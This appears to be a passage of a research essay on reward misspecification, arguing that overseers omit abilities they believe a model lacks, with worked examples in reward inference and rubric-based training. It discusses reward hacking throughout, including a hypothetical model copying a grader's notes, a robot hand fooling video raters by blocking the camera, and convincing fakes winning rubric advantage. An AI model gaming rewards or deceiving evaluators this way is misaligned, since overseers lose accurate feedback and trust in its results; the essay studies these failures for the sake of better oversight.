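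A harmless omission from a reward function can also become harmful as a system improves. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards only the attic. Suppose the owner believes that the battery lasts for just one room. Within that limit, the reward fails to distinguish cleaning the bedroom or kitchen from cleaning nothing, but it never ranks a worse option above a better one. If the battery actually lasts for two rooms, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the latter.

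Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that for any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is a different, non-constant reward that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one straight line. The theorem also doesn't extend to larger sets, such as those that include every policy that gives each action some chance. On such a set, two non-constant rewards that never reverse each other's rankings must rank all the policies identically.

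These theorems concern whether a reversal exists, not whether training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They note that training is unlikely to produce a very good but complicated behaviour by accident if its proxy reward is low, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

A correct reward is also not enough if the overseer misjudges what actions lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and varies the transition probabilities. It proves that, on the same large sets, two models of the world that do not rank all policies identically must rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models makes every policy equally good. The paper is about AI systems that plan with a learned model of the world, but an overseer who compares policies using $\mathcal{D}^H$ is in much the same position.

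The paper also calculates how much a small error can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model whose predictions for a single step are off by at most $\delta$ cannot cause a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ as long as the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

An overseer who is nearly right about every step can still be badly wrong about a long task. With an error of 1% per step, the formula rules out reversals larger than about 0.8 points out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, but over 100 steps it rules out only those larger than about 50 points out of a possible 100.

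### What expert designers do

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how well people write reward functions in practice. They gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design one. The participants were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and a postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. Each earned $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent ranked in the top ten.

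The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the reward the agent received for being only hungry, only thirsty, both or neither.

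Booth and colleagues then worked out the best policy for each reward the experts had submitted. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were as far apart as possible, only 47% did, even though the task was very simple.

Most participants (83%) made the mistake of scoring each situation by how good it seemed, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because that earns a steady 0.3 per step, whereas a trip to the food risks a thirsty walk back at −1 per step. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's terms, the participants misjudged how the agent plans rather than what it can do.

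The study also tested whether people fit rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple algorithm, Q-learning, did with each, then changed its settings and ranked them again. The correlation between rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.04 and 0.12. They repeated the comparison with four algorithms and 107 rewards written by participants, and found correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. With one of the rewards, an agent trained with the algorithm DDQN spent about 232,000 steps without hunger over its training, while an agent trained with A2C spent only 107.

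Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps on any of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, because participants tried about four rewards each and the rankings of rewards barely agree across algorithms. Even a reward picked at random would often lose to one of the others on at least one algorithm. The result shows that the final choices were fragile, but it doesn't show that tuning caused this. The study also covers only one small task.

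Tuning a reward to a particular agent resembles feasibility filtering because both build beliefs about that agent into the reward. Suppose a slow learner rarely finds the food, so the expert adds points for drinking to help it. Those points compensate for that learner's weakness, but they stay in the reward when a better learner replaces it. Nearly all the participants (97%) added such hints, although every available algorithm could learn the task without them. They may have underestimated the algorithms, but Booth and colleagues did not measure this, and habit could explain the hints just as well.

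Filtering differs from tuning in that it leaves something out of the reward because of a belief about behaviour nobody has seen, whereas tuning responds to behaviour the expert has seen and usually adds something. Overseers also tend to notice a badly tuned reward, because the next algorithm performs poorly. If a reward omits the reanalysis, the model will go on producing decent summaries, and the overseer may never suspect that anything is missing.

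### Correcting the reward afterwards

One objection is that designers don't have to get a reward right the first time, because they can train the system, watch what it does and fix the reward. Most of them work this way. In a survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial and error was also used in all eight publications that described their reward design process. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives some theoretical support, showing that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can be disastrous and that letting people update the proxy over time can give better results.

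Correcting a reward function works well when the unwanted behaviour appears during testing, the overseer recognises it, and the mistake does little harm, but is harder in other cases. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race met all three conditions.

Some faults in a reward appear only in particular conditions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) built a method that picks the test environments most likely to reveal these faults. In one case it picked a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward made a self-driving car crash. A tester who looked only at difficult traffic would have missed this fault. With simulated designers, the method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by difficulty.

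Research on the reverse problem, inferring a reward from behaviour, also suggests testing in varied environments. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), infinitely many rewards may fit what an agent does in one environment, but observing it in other well-chosen environments can distinguish the rewards that really differ. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that for one common class of problems, two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

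Overseers may also fail to see what is wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy, gets feedback and revises. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the results. Their ratings of whether a robot arm had done its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark's score (0.78), but the correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoids. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small number, but a humanoid flailing across the floor is easy to judge as unnatural.

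Later rounds of revision in these systems brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly reweighted existing terms. Reweighting cannot penalise copied notes if the reward has no term for copying.

A numerical check can help people choose between rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, followed up Booth's study with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With only the rewards to look at, they picked the better one 65% of the time. With a score that measured how well each reward's ranking of 12 example runs matched an expert's, they picked it 93% of the time. The score is

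$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert put in the same order, $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ the numbers that only the reward or only the expert ties.

The score depends heavily on which examples people rank. For reward A in the literature review, ranking only the two summaries gives a perfect score of 1. Adding the reanalysis and the copied notes gives two pairs in the right order, three in the wrong order and one tie, and the score falls to −0.18. Muslimani and colleagues warn that examples from one region of behaviour can hide faults elsewhere, and recommend a varied set. An overseer who includes only behaviour they think possible can get a high score for a reward that misranks the behaviour they left out.

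Watching and correcting helps least with good options that nobody asked for. Under reward A the overseer will probably keep seeing summaries, which seem to confirm that the system can only write summaries.

One way around this is to ask people about outcomes that have never occurred. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) has designers list their objectives and ask why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". They then compare invented outcomes to set each objective's weight. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) also uses imagined outcomes, many of them physically implausible, for tasks such as pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Its method matched or beat methods that learned from real runs, though the preferences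 came from a known reward or a language model rather than from people.

Beliefs about feasibility can still affect Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method. Before the method generates hypothetical outcomes, a language model standing in for the overseer selects what to measure and estimates the likely range of each quantity. If it estimates that a literature review covers between 5 and 20 papers, none of the hypothetical reviews will cover 400.

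## What a learner infers from an option nobody mentioned

An AI system can treat a written standard as evidence of what the overseer wants, rather than taking it literally. Researchers call this reward inference. It might reduce the damage from feasibility filtering, because a learner that has worked out the true objective could judge options the overseer never mentioned. But if the learner assumes the overseer considered and rejected an unmentioned option, it will conclude that the overseer does not want it, even if the overseer left it out only because they thought it was impossible.

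### Choices and choice sets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret many kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations, instructions, written rewards and even switching a robot off. Each is a choice $c$ from a set of alternatives $C$, called the choice set. If $r(c)$ is how much the person values the behaviour that $c$ leads to, they choose $c$ with probability

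$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best option more often. The learner starts with a probability for each reward the person might have. It multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that reward would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

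When someone compares two outputs, the choice set is explicitly those two outputs. In most other cases, the learner has to guess it. For an instruction, the choice set is everything else the person might have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said that, so the robot can infer that it should still go somewhere. This works because "stay still" is easy to think of and say. Jeon and colleagues warn that a choice set the learner cannot observe is risky, since a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward.

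### Ten papers or 400

Suppose the overseer of the literature review asks for a review of ten papers, but the system could cover 400. The learner has two theories about the overseer and initially gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Option | Worth if the overseer values coverage | Worth if the overseer values brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers | 1 | 1 |
| 400 papers | 5 | 0 |

Let $\beta$ be 1. An overseer who considers both options will ask for ten papers with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^5)$, or about 0.018, if they value coverage, and $e^1/(e^1+e^0)$, or about 0.731, if they value brevity. A learner that models the overseer as considering both options therefore lowers the probability of "values coverage" from 0.5 to $0.018/(0.018+0.731)$, or about 0.024.

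If the learner knows that ten papers was the only option the overseer considered, the sum in the formula has a single term, and both kinds of overseer ask for ten papers with probability 1. The request is then no evidence of which kind the overseer is, and the probability of "values coverage" stays at 0.5.

Now suppose the overseer does value coverage but believes that no model could read 400 papers. The learner that assumed the overseer considered both options puts the probability that they value coverage at only about 2%. More evidence of the same kind makes this error worse, since a second request for ten papers lowers that probability to about 0.06%.

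A learner can also be unsure whether the overseer thought of 400 papers. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they did, the probability it assigns to "values coverage" falls only to 0.37. If it is 90% sure that they did, the probability falls to 0.13, which is still more than five times as high as it would be if the learner were certain.

### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because the flashy wrapping caught their eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

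Freedman and colleagues divided such errors into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person had considered the best option across both sets, and B if that option was only in the robot's assumed set. The number depends on how the two sets relate.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Person considered the best option | Person did not consider the best option |
|---|---|---|
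| Smaller than the person's | A1: mean regret 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| Larger than the person's | A2: mean regret −0.04 | B2: mean regret 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | A3: mean regret −0.001 | B3: mean regret 2.059 |

The regret figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grid worlds, some containing lava. A robot had to learn how much a simulated person minded lava and how much they minded long routes. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set. The robot interpreted the demonstration once assuming the correct choice set and once assuming a wrong one. Regret is how much worse the robot did with the wrong set, measured by the person's true reward, so negative regret means the error helped. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 cases in each class. The median regret was zero in every class, and a few bad cases account for most of the averages.

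Feasibility filtering shrinks the overseer's choice set. If the learner assumes the overseer considered everything the system can do, it works from a larger set than the overseer did. This error is A2 if the overseer dismissed only options worse than the best one they considered, such as copying the grader's notes, and B2 if they dismissed the best option, such as covering 400 papers when they value coverage.

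The error can even help in A2. A learner that wrongly believes the overseer considered copying the notes and rejected it will conclude that the overseer dislikes copying, which is true. In B2, the same reasoning leads the learner to conclude that the overseer dislikes something they would love. The average regrets fit this pattern only loosely, because results within each class varied far more than the two averages differed.

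Feasibility filtering gives the learner no warning that it has assumed the wrong set of options. When a person chooses something outside a robot's assumed set, the robot can tell that its assumption was wrong and fall back on safe behaviour. But an overseer who filters always chooses from within the learner's larger set, so the learner never sees such a choice.

B3 was the worst class by far, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the simulated person had two poor routes and took the slightly better one. The robot's set contained that route and several better ones, but not the route the person had rejected. To the robot, the person seemed to have picked the worst route, so it inferred that they wanted to walk a long way through lava. An overseer could end up in B3 by dismissing things the system can do and also considering things it cannot do. The learner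 then leaves those impossible options out of its own set.

In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person rejected, so their choice cannot look like the worst one if they had a worse alternative. This gives the overseer of the literature review little protection. If they also considered a careless summary, worth 0 under both theories, the probability of "values coverage" falls to 0.030 instead of 0.024. Rejecting the careless summary is evidence that they want care, but hardly any evidence about coverage.

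Freedman and colleagues also tested one realistic bias. In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The best route avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed they had considered and rejected the better route, and it learned a poor reward, with a regret of 0.666. This setup matches B2 and is the closest of these experiments to feasibility filtering, although the person overlooked the better route because of how they understood "goal", not because they thought the robot could not take it.

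A theorem in the same paper gives two conditions under which these errors do no harm on average. The person must make the same choice whichever set they see, and each pair of sets must be as likely as the same pair swapped. Swapping the sets then turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. Feasibility filtering breaks the second condition because it always makes the overseer's set the smaller one. It also breaks the first when the lost option is good, since an overseer who values coverage would have asked for 400 papers if they had thought it possible.

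All these results come from simulated demonstrations in small grids, mostly with randomly drawn choice sets. Freedman and colleagues list written rewards among the kinds of feedback whose choice sets a robot has to guess, but their experiments included no written rewards or other specifications.

### Whether to assume too much or too little

A learner will often get the choice set wrong, so it would help to know which error is safer. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) considers people who teach an assistive robot arm by steering it with a joystick. Someone who wants the arm to carry coffee upright may be unable to stop it from tilting the cup. A robot that assumes this person could have demonstrated any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill some coffee. The person's limited skill shrinks the choice set in the same way that a belief about the robot would.

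Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it can learn nothing. The ten-paper example shows both outcomes, where the learner that assumed too much ended near 0.02 and a learner that considers only ten papers stays at 0.5.

The proofs assume that people always choose their best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports theoretical findings that reward inference based on this assumption is not robust to any error in the model of the person, while the noisier formula of Jeon and colleagues tolerates quite a range of errors.

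A robot can't just wait for people to reveal their choice set, because they are trying to teach it and seldom demonstrate things they don't want. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and $\beta$ is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot therefore generates the alternatives itself, by producing versions of each demonstration that are noisier, use fewer joystick commands or use steadier commands. The person should be able to do all of these, and most spill more coffee. Compared with them, the demonstration looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

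The same approach would help the overseer of the literature review. The learner could compare the request for ten papers with a simpler option, such as a summary of three papers, instead of with 400 papers. If the three-paper summary is worth 0 to someone who values coverage and 1, the same as ten papers, to someone who values brevity, then asking for ten is evidence for coverage. The learner's probability that the overseer values coverage rises from 0.5 to 0.59.

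Jonnavittula and Losey had ten students use a joystick to demonstrate three tasks on a robot arm: dropping rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker precisely, and carrying coffee. They made each task too hard to demonstrate properly, for example by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved across the table. Their method estimated the true reward more accurately than a standard method that assumes people can demonstrate anything, and produced behaviour closer to what the students wanted. It also outperformed a method that used only noisy alternatives, and the students rated it higher than both. The sample was small, though, and the method's settings may need adjusting for each new task. The method can also waste good evidence, because a skilled person who tilts the cup on purpose would look like a clumsy one trying to keep it level.

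Freedman and colleagues suggest the opposite, assuming a large choice set, because this makes A2, which was slightly helpful, more likely and B3 less likely. Their robots in A2 and B2 also tended to be underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident. This difference may come from the noisy choices in Freedman and colleagues' model, where extra options can be evidence both for and against the same reward.

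For feasibility filtering, assuming a small option set seems better when the missing options are good, and assuming a large one seems better when they are bad. A learner whose set contains some but not all of the options the overseer considered, and no others, can only make an A1 error. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, that error led to an average regret of 0.04, against 0.228 for B2. If the set also includes an option the overseer did not consider, the learner could make a B3 error instead. Simpler versions of what the overseer asked for are probably safe to include, because someone who believes a model can summarise ten papers will also believe it can summarise three.

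### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward function is also a choice, since its designer could have written a different one. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses this to infer the true reward from the written one. It needs to know the environment the designer had in mind and a range of rewards that the designer might truly hold. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the intended environment:

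$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

$\tilde{w}$ is the written reward, $w^*$ is the true one and $\tilde{M}$ is the intended environment. $\xi$ is the route the robot takes in $\tilde{M}$ when it follows the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts what it meets on the way, such as squares of grass. The formula comes from Jeon and colleagues, with written rewards as the options.

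The written reward is therefore evidence only of what the designer wants in the environment they expected. If a designer never expected lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that forbids it would have produced the same behaviour in every case they had in mind. The robot should treat the two as equally likely, although the designer wrote the first. It then plans cautiously by sampling rewards the designer might have intended and choosing the route with the best worst-case score across the sample.

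Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer named Alice wrote a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She designed it for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, where the robot had a separate signal for each kind of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, which Alice had not mentioned. It did about as well when each square gave it only 50 raw measurements, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that knew only grass, dirt and targets. The robot then had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. This made it harder to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and to work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

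In the literature review example, the intended environment is one where the system can only write summaries. Reward A is the original rubric. Reward B adds points for the reanalysis and deducts points for copying. Reward C is like B but deducts 10 points for the reanalysis, perhaps because the overseer does not want a model handling patients' data. All three rewards work equally well in the intended environment.

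| Option | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful ten-paper summary | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reanalysis of 400 papers | 5 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Copy of the grader's notes | 6 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A cautious planner writes the summary, whereas a system that followed reward A literally would have copied the notes. But the cautious planner also avoids the reanalysis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

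### If the designer misjudged the environment

In Lavaland, the intended environment is a real map, and the robot has a copy of it. When an overseer leaves out options they think are infeasible, the intended environment exists only in their head. The training data and test logs come from the real system, which may already be able to copy the notes, so a learner that uses the real environment as $\tilde{M}$ can make a serious mistake.

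Suppose the overseer could have written either reward A or reward B, the system always takes the option with the highest score, and $\beta$ is 1. In the environment the overseer believes in, both rewards lead to the careful summary. The overseer is therefore equally likely to write A whichever reward they truly hold, so the learner stays undecided between the two.

In the real environment, reward A leads to copied notes and reward B leads to the reanalysis. An overseer whose true reward is B values these outcomes at −10 and 10, so they would write A with probability $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{10})$, or about 2 in a billion. An overseer whose true reward is A values them at 6 and 5, and would write A with probability 0.73. When the overseer writes A, the learner therefore almost rules out B, the overseer's true reward, and infers that the overseer is happy with copied notes.

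The method fails here because it assumes the designer's reward worked in the intended environment, and reward A does not work in the real environment. Using the environment the overseer believes in would solve this, but the learner would have to know what the overseer believes. Even then, if the overseer is wrong about what an action does, there may be no single reward that works in both the believed and the real environment, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's example of the two switches.

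Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a simple model that treats designers' errors as independent, and left systematic errors to future work. The errors that feasibility filtering causes are systematic. If ten overseers all believe that models cannot reanalyse data, their ten rubrics will have the same gap, and a learner that treats the rubrics as independent evidence will become more confident with each one.

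### Beliefs that change ratings

Showing people two outputs and asking which is better removes the need to guess which options they considered, but their beliefs about the system can still affect their answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Even if they want the same thing, people who expect the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, and people who expect it to swerve should prefer the inland one.

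Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated driving. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips, one showing faster driving and the other safer driving. Of 259 participants, 138 remained after attention checks and balancing of the groups. Those who had seen the crashes favoured the safer clips more than those who had seen good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

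This is direct evidence that what people see of a system's abilities can change the feedback they give it. The crash video might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. But when Dandekar and colleagues asked which skills the car needed to learn, those who had seen the crashes gave answers that were more negative about its safety, which suggests that their view of the car did change. The study does not measure feasibility filtering, because participants compared clips and could not leave anything out.

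Underestimating a system can hurt its performance even when the overseer sees both options. Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated grid world with cliffs, using preferences from a program that played the overseer. An agent that never moved at random averaged 7.92 points when the overseer knew this, but 3.49 when the overseer believed it moved at random 10% of the time. Accurate beliefs were not always best, though. An agent that did move at random 10% of the time averaged 3.11 points when the overseer thought it never did, and 1.47 when the overseer knew the true rate.

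A learner that knows what people believe may be able to separate their beliefs from their goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reports experiments in which a learner recovered the same reward from two people who shared a goal but chose differently because they believed different things about the environment.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea for evaluators who misunderstand what a system has done. In an early experiment that the paper mentions, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes praised the hand when it had only placed itself between the ball and the camera. If the learner took into account that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, it could treat their praise as praise for grasping, which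 is what they wanted.

In their model, people judge behaviour by its features. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in behaviour $\xi$, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present when they see observation $o$, and $R(\omega)$ how much they like it. The evaluator's rating and the true value of the behaviour are then

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R(\omega), \qquad G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

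A learner that knows $\epsilon$ can solve for $R$ from the ratings, then calculate the true value from $R$ and the real features.

An overseer might believe that models cannot reanalyse data, rate an accurate summary 5, and take off 8 points for invented statistics. If the system adds a genuine reanalysis to its summary, this overseer will assume that it made up the statistics and rate the review −3. A learner that takes this rating literally will infer that adding a reanalysis makes a review 8 points worse, while one that accounts for the overseer's belief will correctly infer that the overseer hates invented statistics.

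The learner still has no evidence of what the overseers think of a real reanalysis, because they have never believed they were looking at one. In the formula, $\epsilon$ for that feature is zero in every observation, so the value of $R$ for it does not affect any rating. Lang and Forré give a similar example with code. If an evaluator never notices a security hole, their ratings are equally consistent with disliking security holes and with liking them.

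The inference is certain to work if the real features of every possible behaviour can be written as weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations. This requires the evaluator to sometimes believe that each bad feature that can occur is present, though they do not have to spot it every time. In the code example, adding one program whose security hole the evaluator notices is enough to settle the question, even though they still miss the hole in another program. For the literature review, one reanalysis that the overseer accepts as genuine and rates 10 would show that a reanalysis adds 5 points.

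Knowledge about people's values can sometimes make up for missing feedback. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner needs four ratings to work out what a child likes in stories, but only three if it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. A learner that knew how much overseers generally value a reanalysis compared with a good summary could make a similar inference without a demonstration.

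The learner also has to know what the evaluator believes, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic in practice. They prove that the learner can instead use a more general model of those beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building this model from features in a large AI model's internal representations. They would then imitate the evaluator's beliefs by prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this imitation the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it.

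## Rubrics that stop at what their writers thought possible

Training on a rubric usually optimizes the score as given, with no attempt to infer what the overseer meant. If no criterion mentions an ability, that ability can affect training only through criteria written for something else, and those may penalize it.

### From marks to advantages

In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge (usually another language model) marks each one against the rubric, and the training program compares the scores. How far it then pushes the model towards or away from an answer depends on the answer's advantage. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, use the standard formula:

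$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the overseer of the literature review uses a rubric with five criteria worth one mark each, including that the review fits on four pages. The model writes three summaries and one review that also reanalyses the data. All four answers miss the same important trial, so each scores 4. Because the scores are tied, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

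Now suppose the reanalysis runs onto a fifth page and loses a mark for length.

| Answer | Score if all fit | Advantage | Score if the reanalysis is too long | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three summaries | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Reanalysis | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |

The mean falls to 3.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The reanalysis therefore has an advantage of −0.75/0.43, or about −1.73, so training now moves the model away from its best answer.

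When the other answers tie, the size of the deduction makes almost no difference. If three answers tie and the fourth scores $d$ less, the fourth is $3d/4$ below the mean and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}\,d/4$, so its advantage is $-\sqrt{3}$ whatever $d$ is. Losing a tenth of a mark for a long paragraph then has the same effect as losing ten marks for invented data. In a group of eight, the size Tian and colleagues used, a single low score gives an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$, or −2.65. The penalty is smaller when the other answers differ too. If the three summaries had scored 5, 4 and 3, a reanalysis with a score of 3 would have an advantage of −0.90.

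By the same arithmetic, a small change can repair the omission. If all four reviews fit on four pages, a criterion worth a tenth of a mark for a sound reanalysis would give the review that contains one an advantage of 1.73. If the reanalysis makes that review too long, the criterion has to be worth more than the mark the review loses for length. An overseer who believed the reanalysis was possible could have written either version in a minute.

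### Criteria that no longer separate answers

Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. A saturated criterion adds the same amount to each score, so it cancels out of the advantages. When they trained a small model to write video scripts, more of the original criteria became saturated as the model improved.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem at the top of the scale. Rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones well, but are worse at separating good answers from excellent ones. The survey cites work showing that errors among the highest-scoring answers harm training the most.

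Having experts write the criteria does not remove this limit. HealthBench, a medical test, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, but an answer gets the top score once it meets all the criteria that apply to it. If a model began giving better medical answers than those physicians could, its score might not show it. Someone would have to compare the answers directly, and such comparisons can disagree sharply with rubrics. The survey reports that in JudgmentBench, a test on legal work, rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the quality of the answers, whereas comparing answers in pairs reached 0.908. This suggests that lawyers can recognise quality they have trouble turning into a checklist, though it doesn't show that disbelief in the models' abilities caused the gaps.

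Tied scores are common even when the rubrics change during training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to alternate between writing answers and writing rubrics, and tested it on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. On 27% to 32% of the prompts, all the answers to a prompt got the same score, and this share rose to 44% by step 1,000. By step 600, the share of rubrics in a valid format had risen from 70% to 99%, but the share of prompts with tied scores had barely changed.

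A tie can mean that the rubric misses a real difference between answers or that there is none. Chen, Jiang and colleagues built a method, RACE, that separates these cases by measuring how much the answers vary in wording and meaning. If the scores tie and the answers are nearly identical, RACE ignores the group of answers. If the answers vary, it treats the tie as a rubric failure and uses the group to train a better rubric writer. RACE should treat a tie between three summaries and a reanalysis as a rubric failure.

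A criterion that every answer fails, such as one requiring a sound reanalysis, also cancels out. The first answer to meet it then gets a large advantage. An overseer therefore risks little by including a criterion that the model cannot yet meet, provided the judge can tell a sound reanalysis from a fake. Otherwise, the first convincing fake will get the large advantage.

Some automatic methods remove such criteria anyway. The training method in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) writes new criteria during training and deletes any on which all the answers in a group score the same, including criteria that no answer meets. This has the same effect as feasibility filtering, although it depends on the model's recent answers rather than on a belief about what the model can do. Criteria written before training are exempt. Tian and colleagues' method for individual prompts replaces only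 criteria that every answer fully meets, because low scores across all answers may indicate a requirement the model does not yet meet.

### Criteria that come from the answers people have seen

An overseer who does not know what a model can do could look at its answers before writing the rubric. Many people already do this, intentionally or not. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine industry practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task and asks the user to mark sample outputs as good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some who graded first still changed their criteria as they saw more outputs, and went back to change earlier grades.

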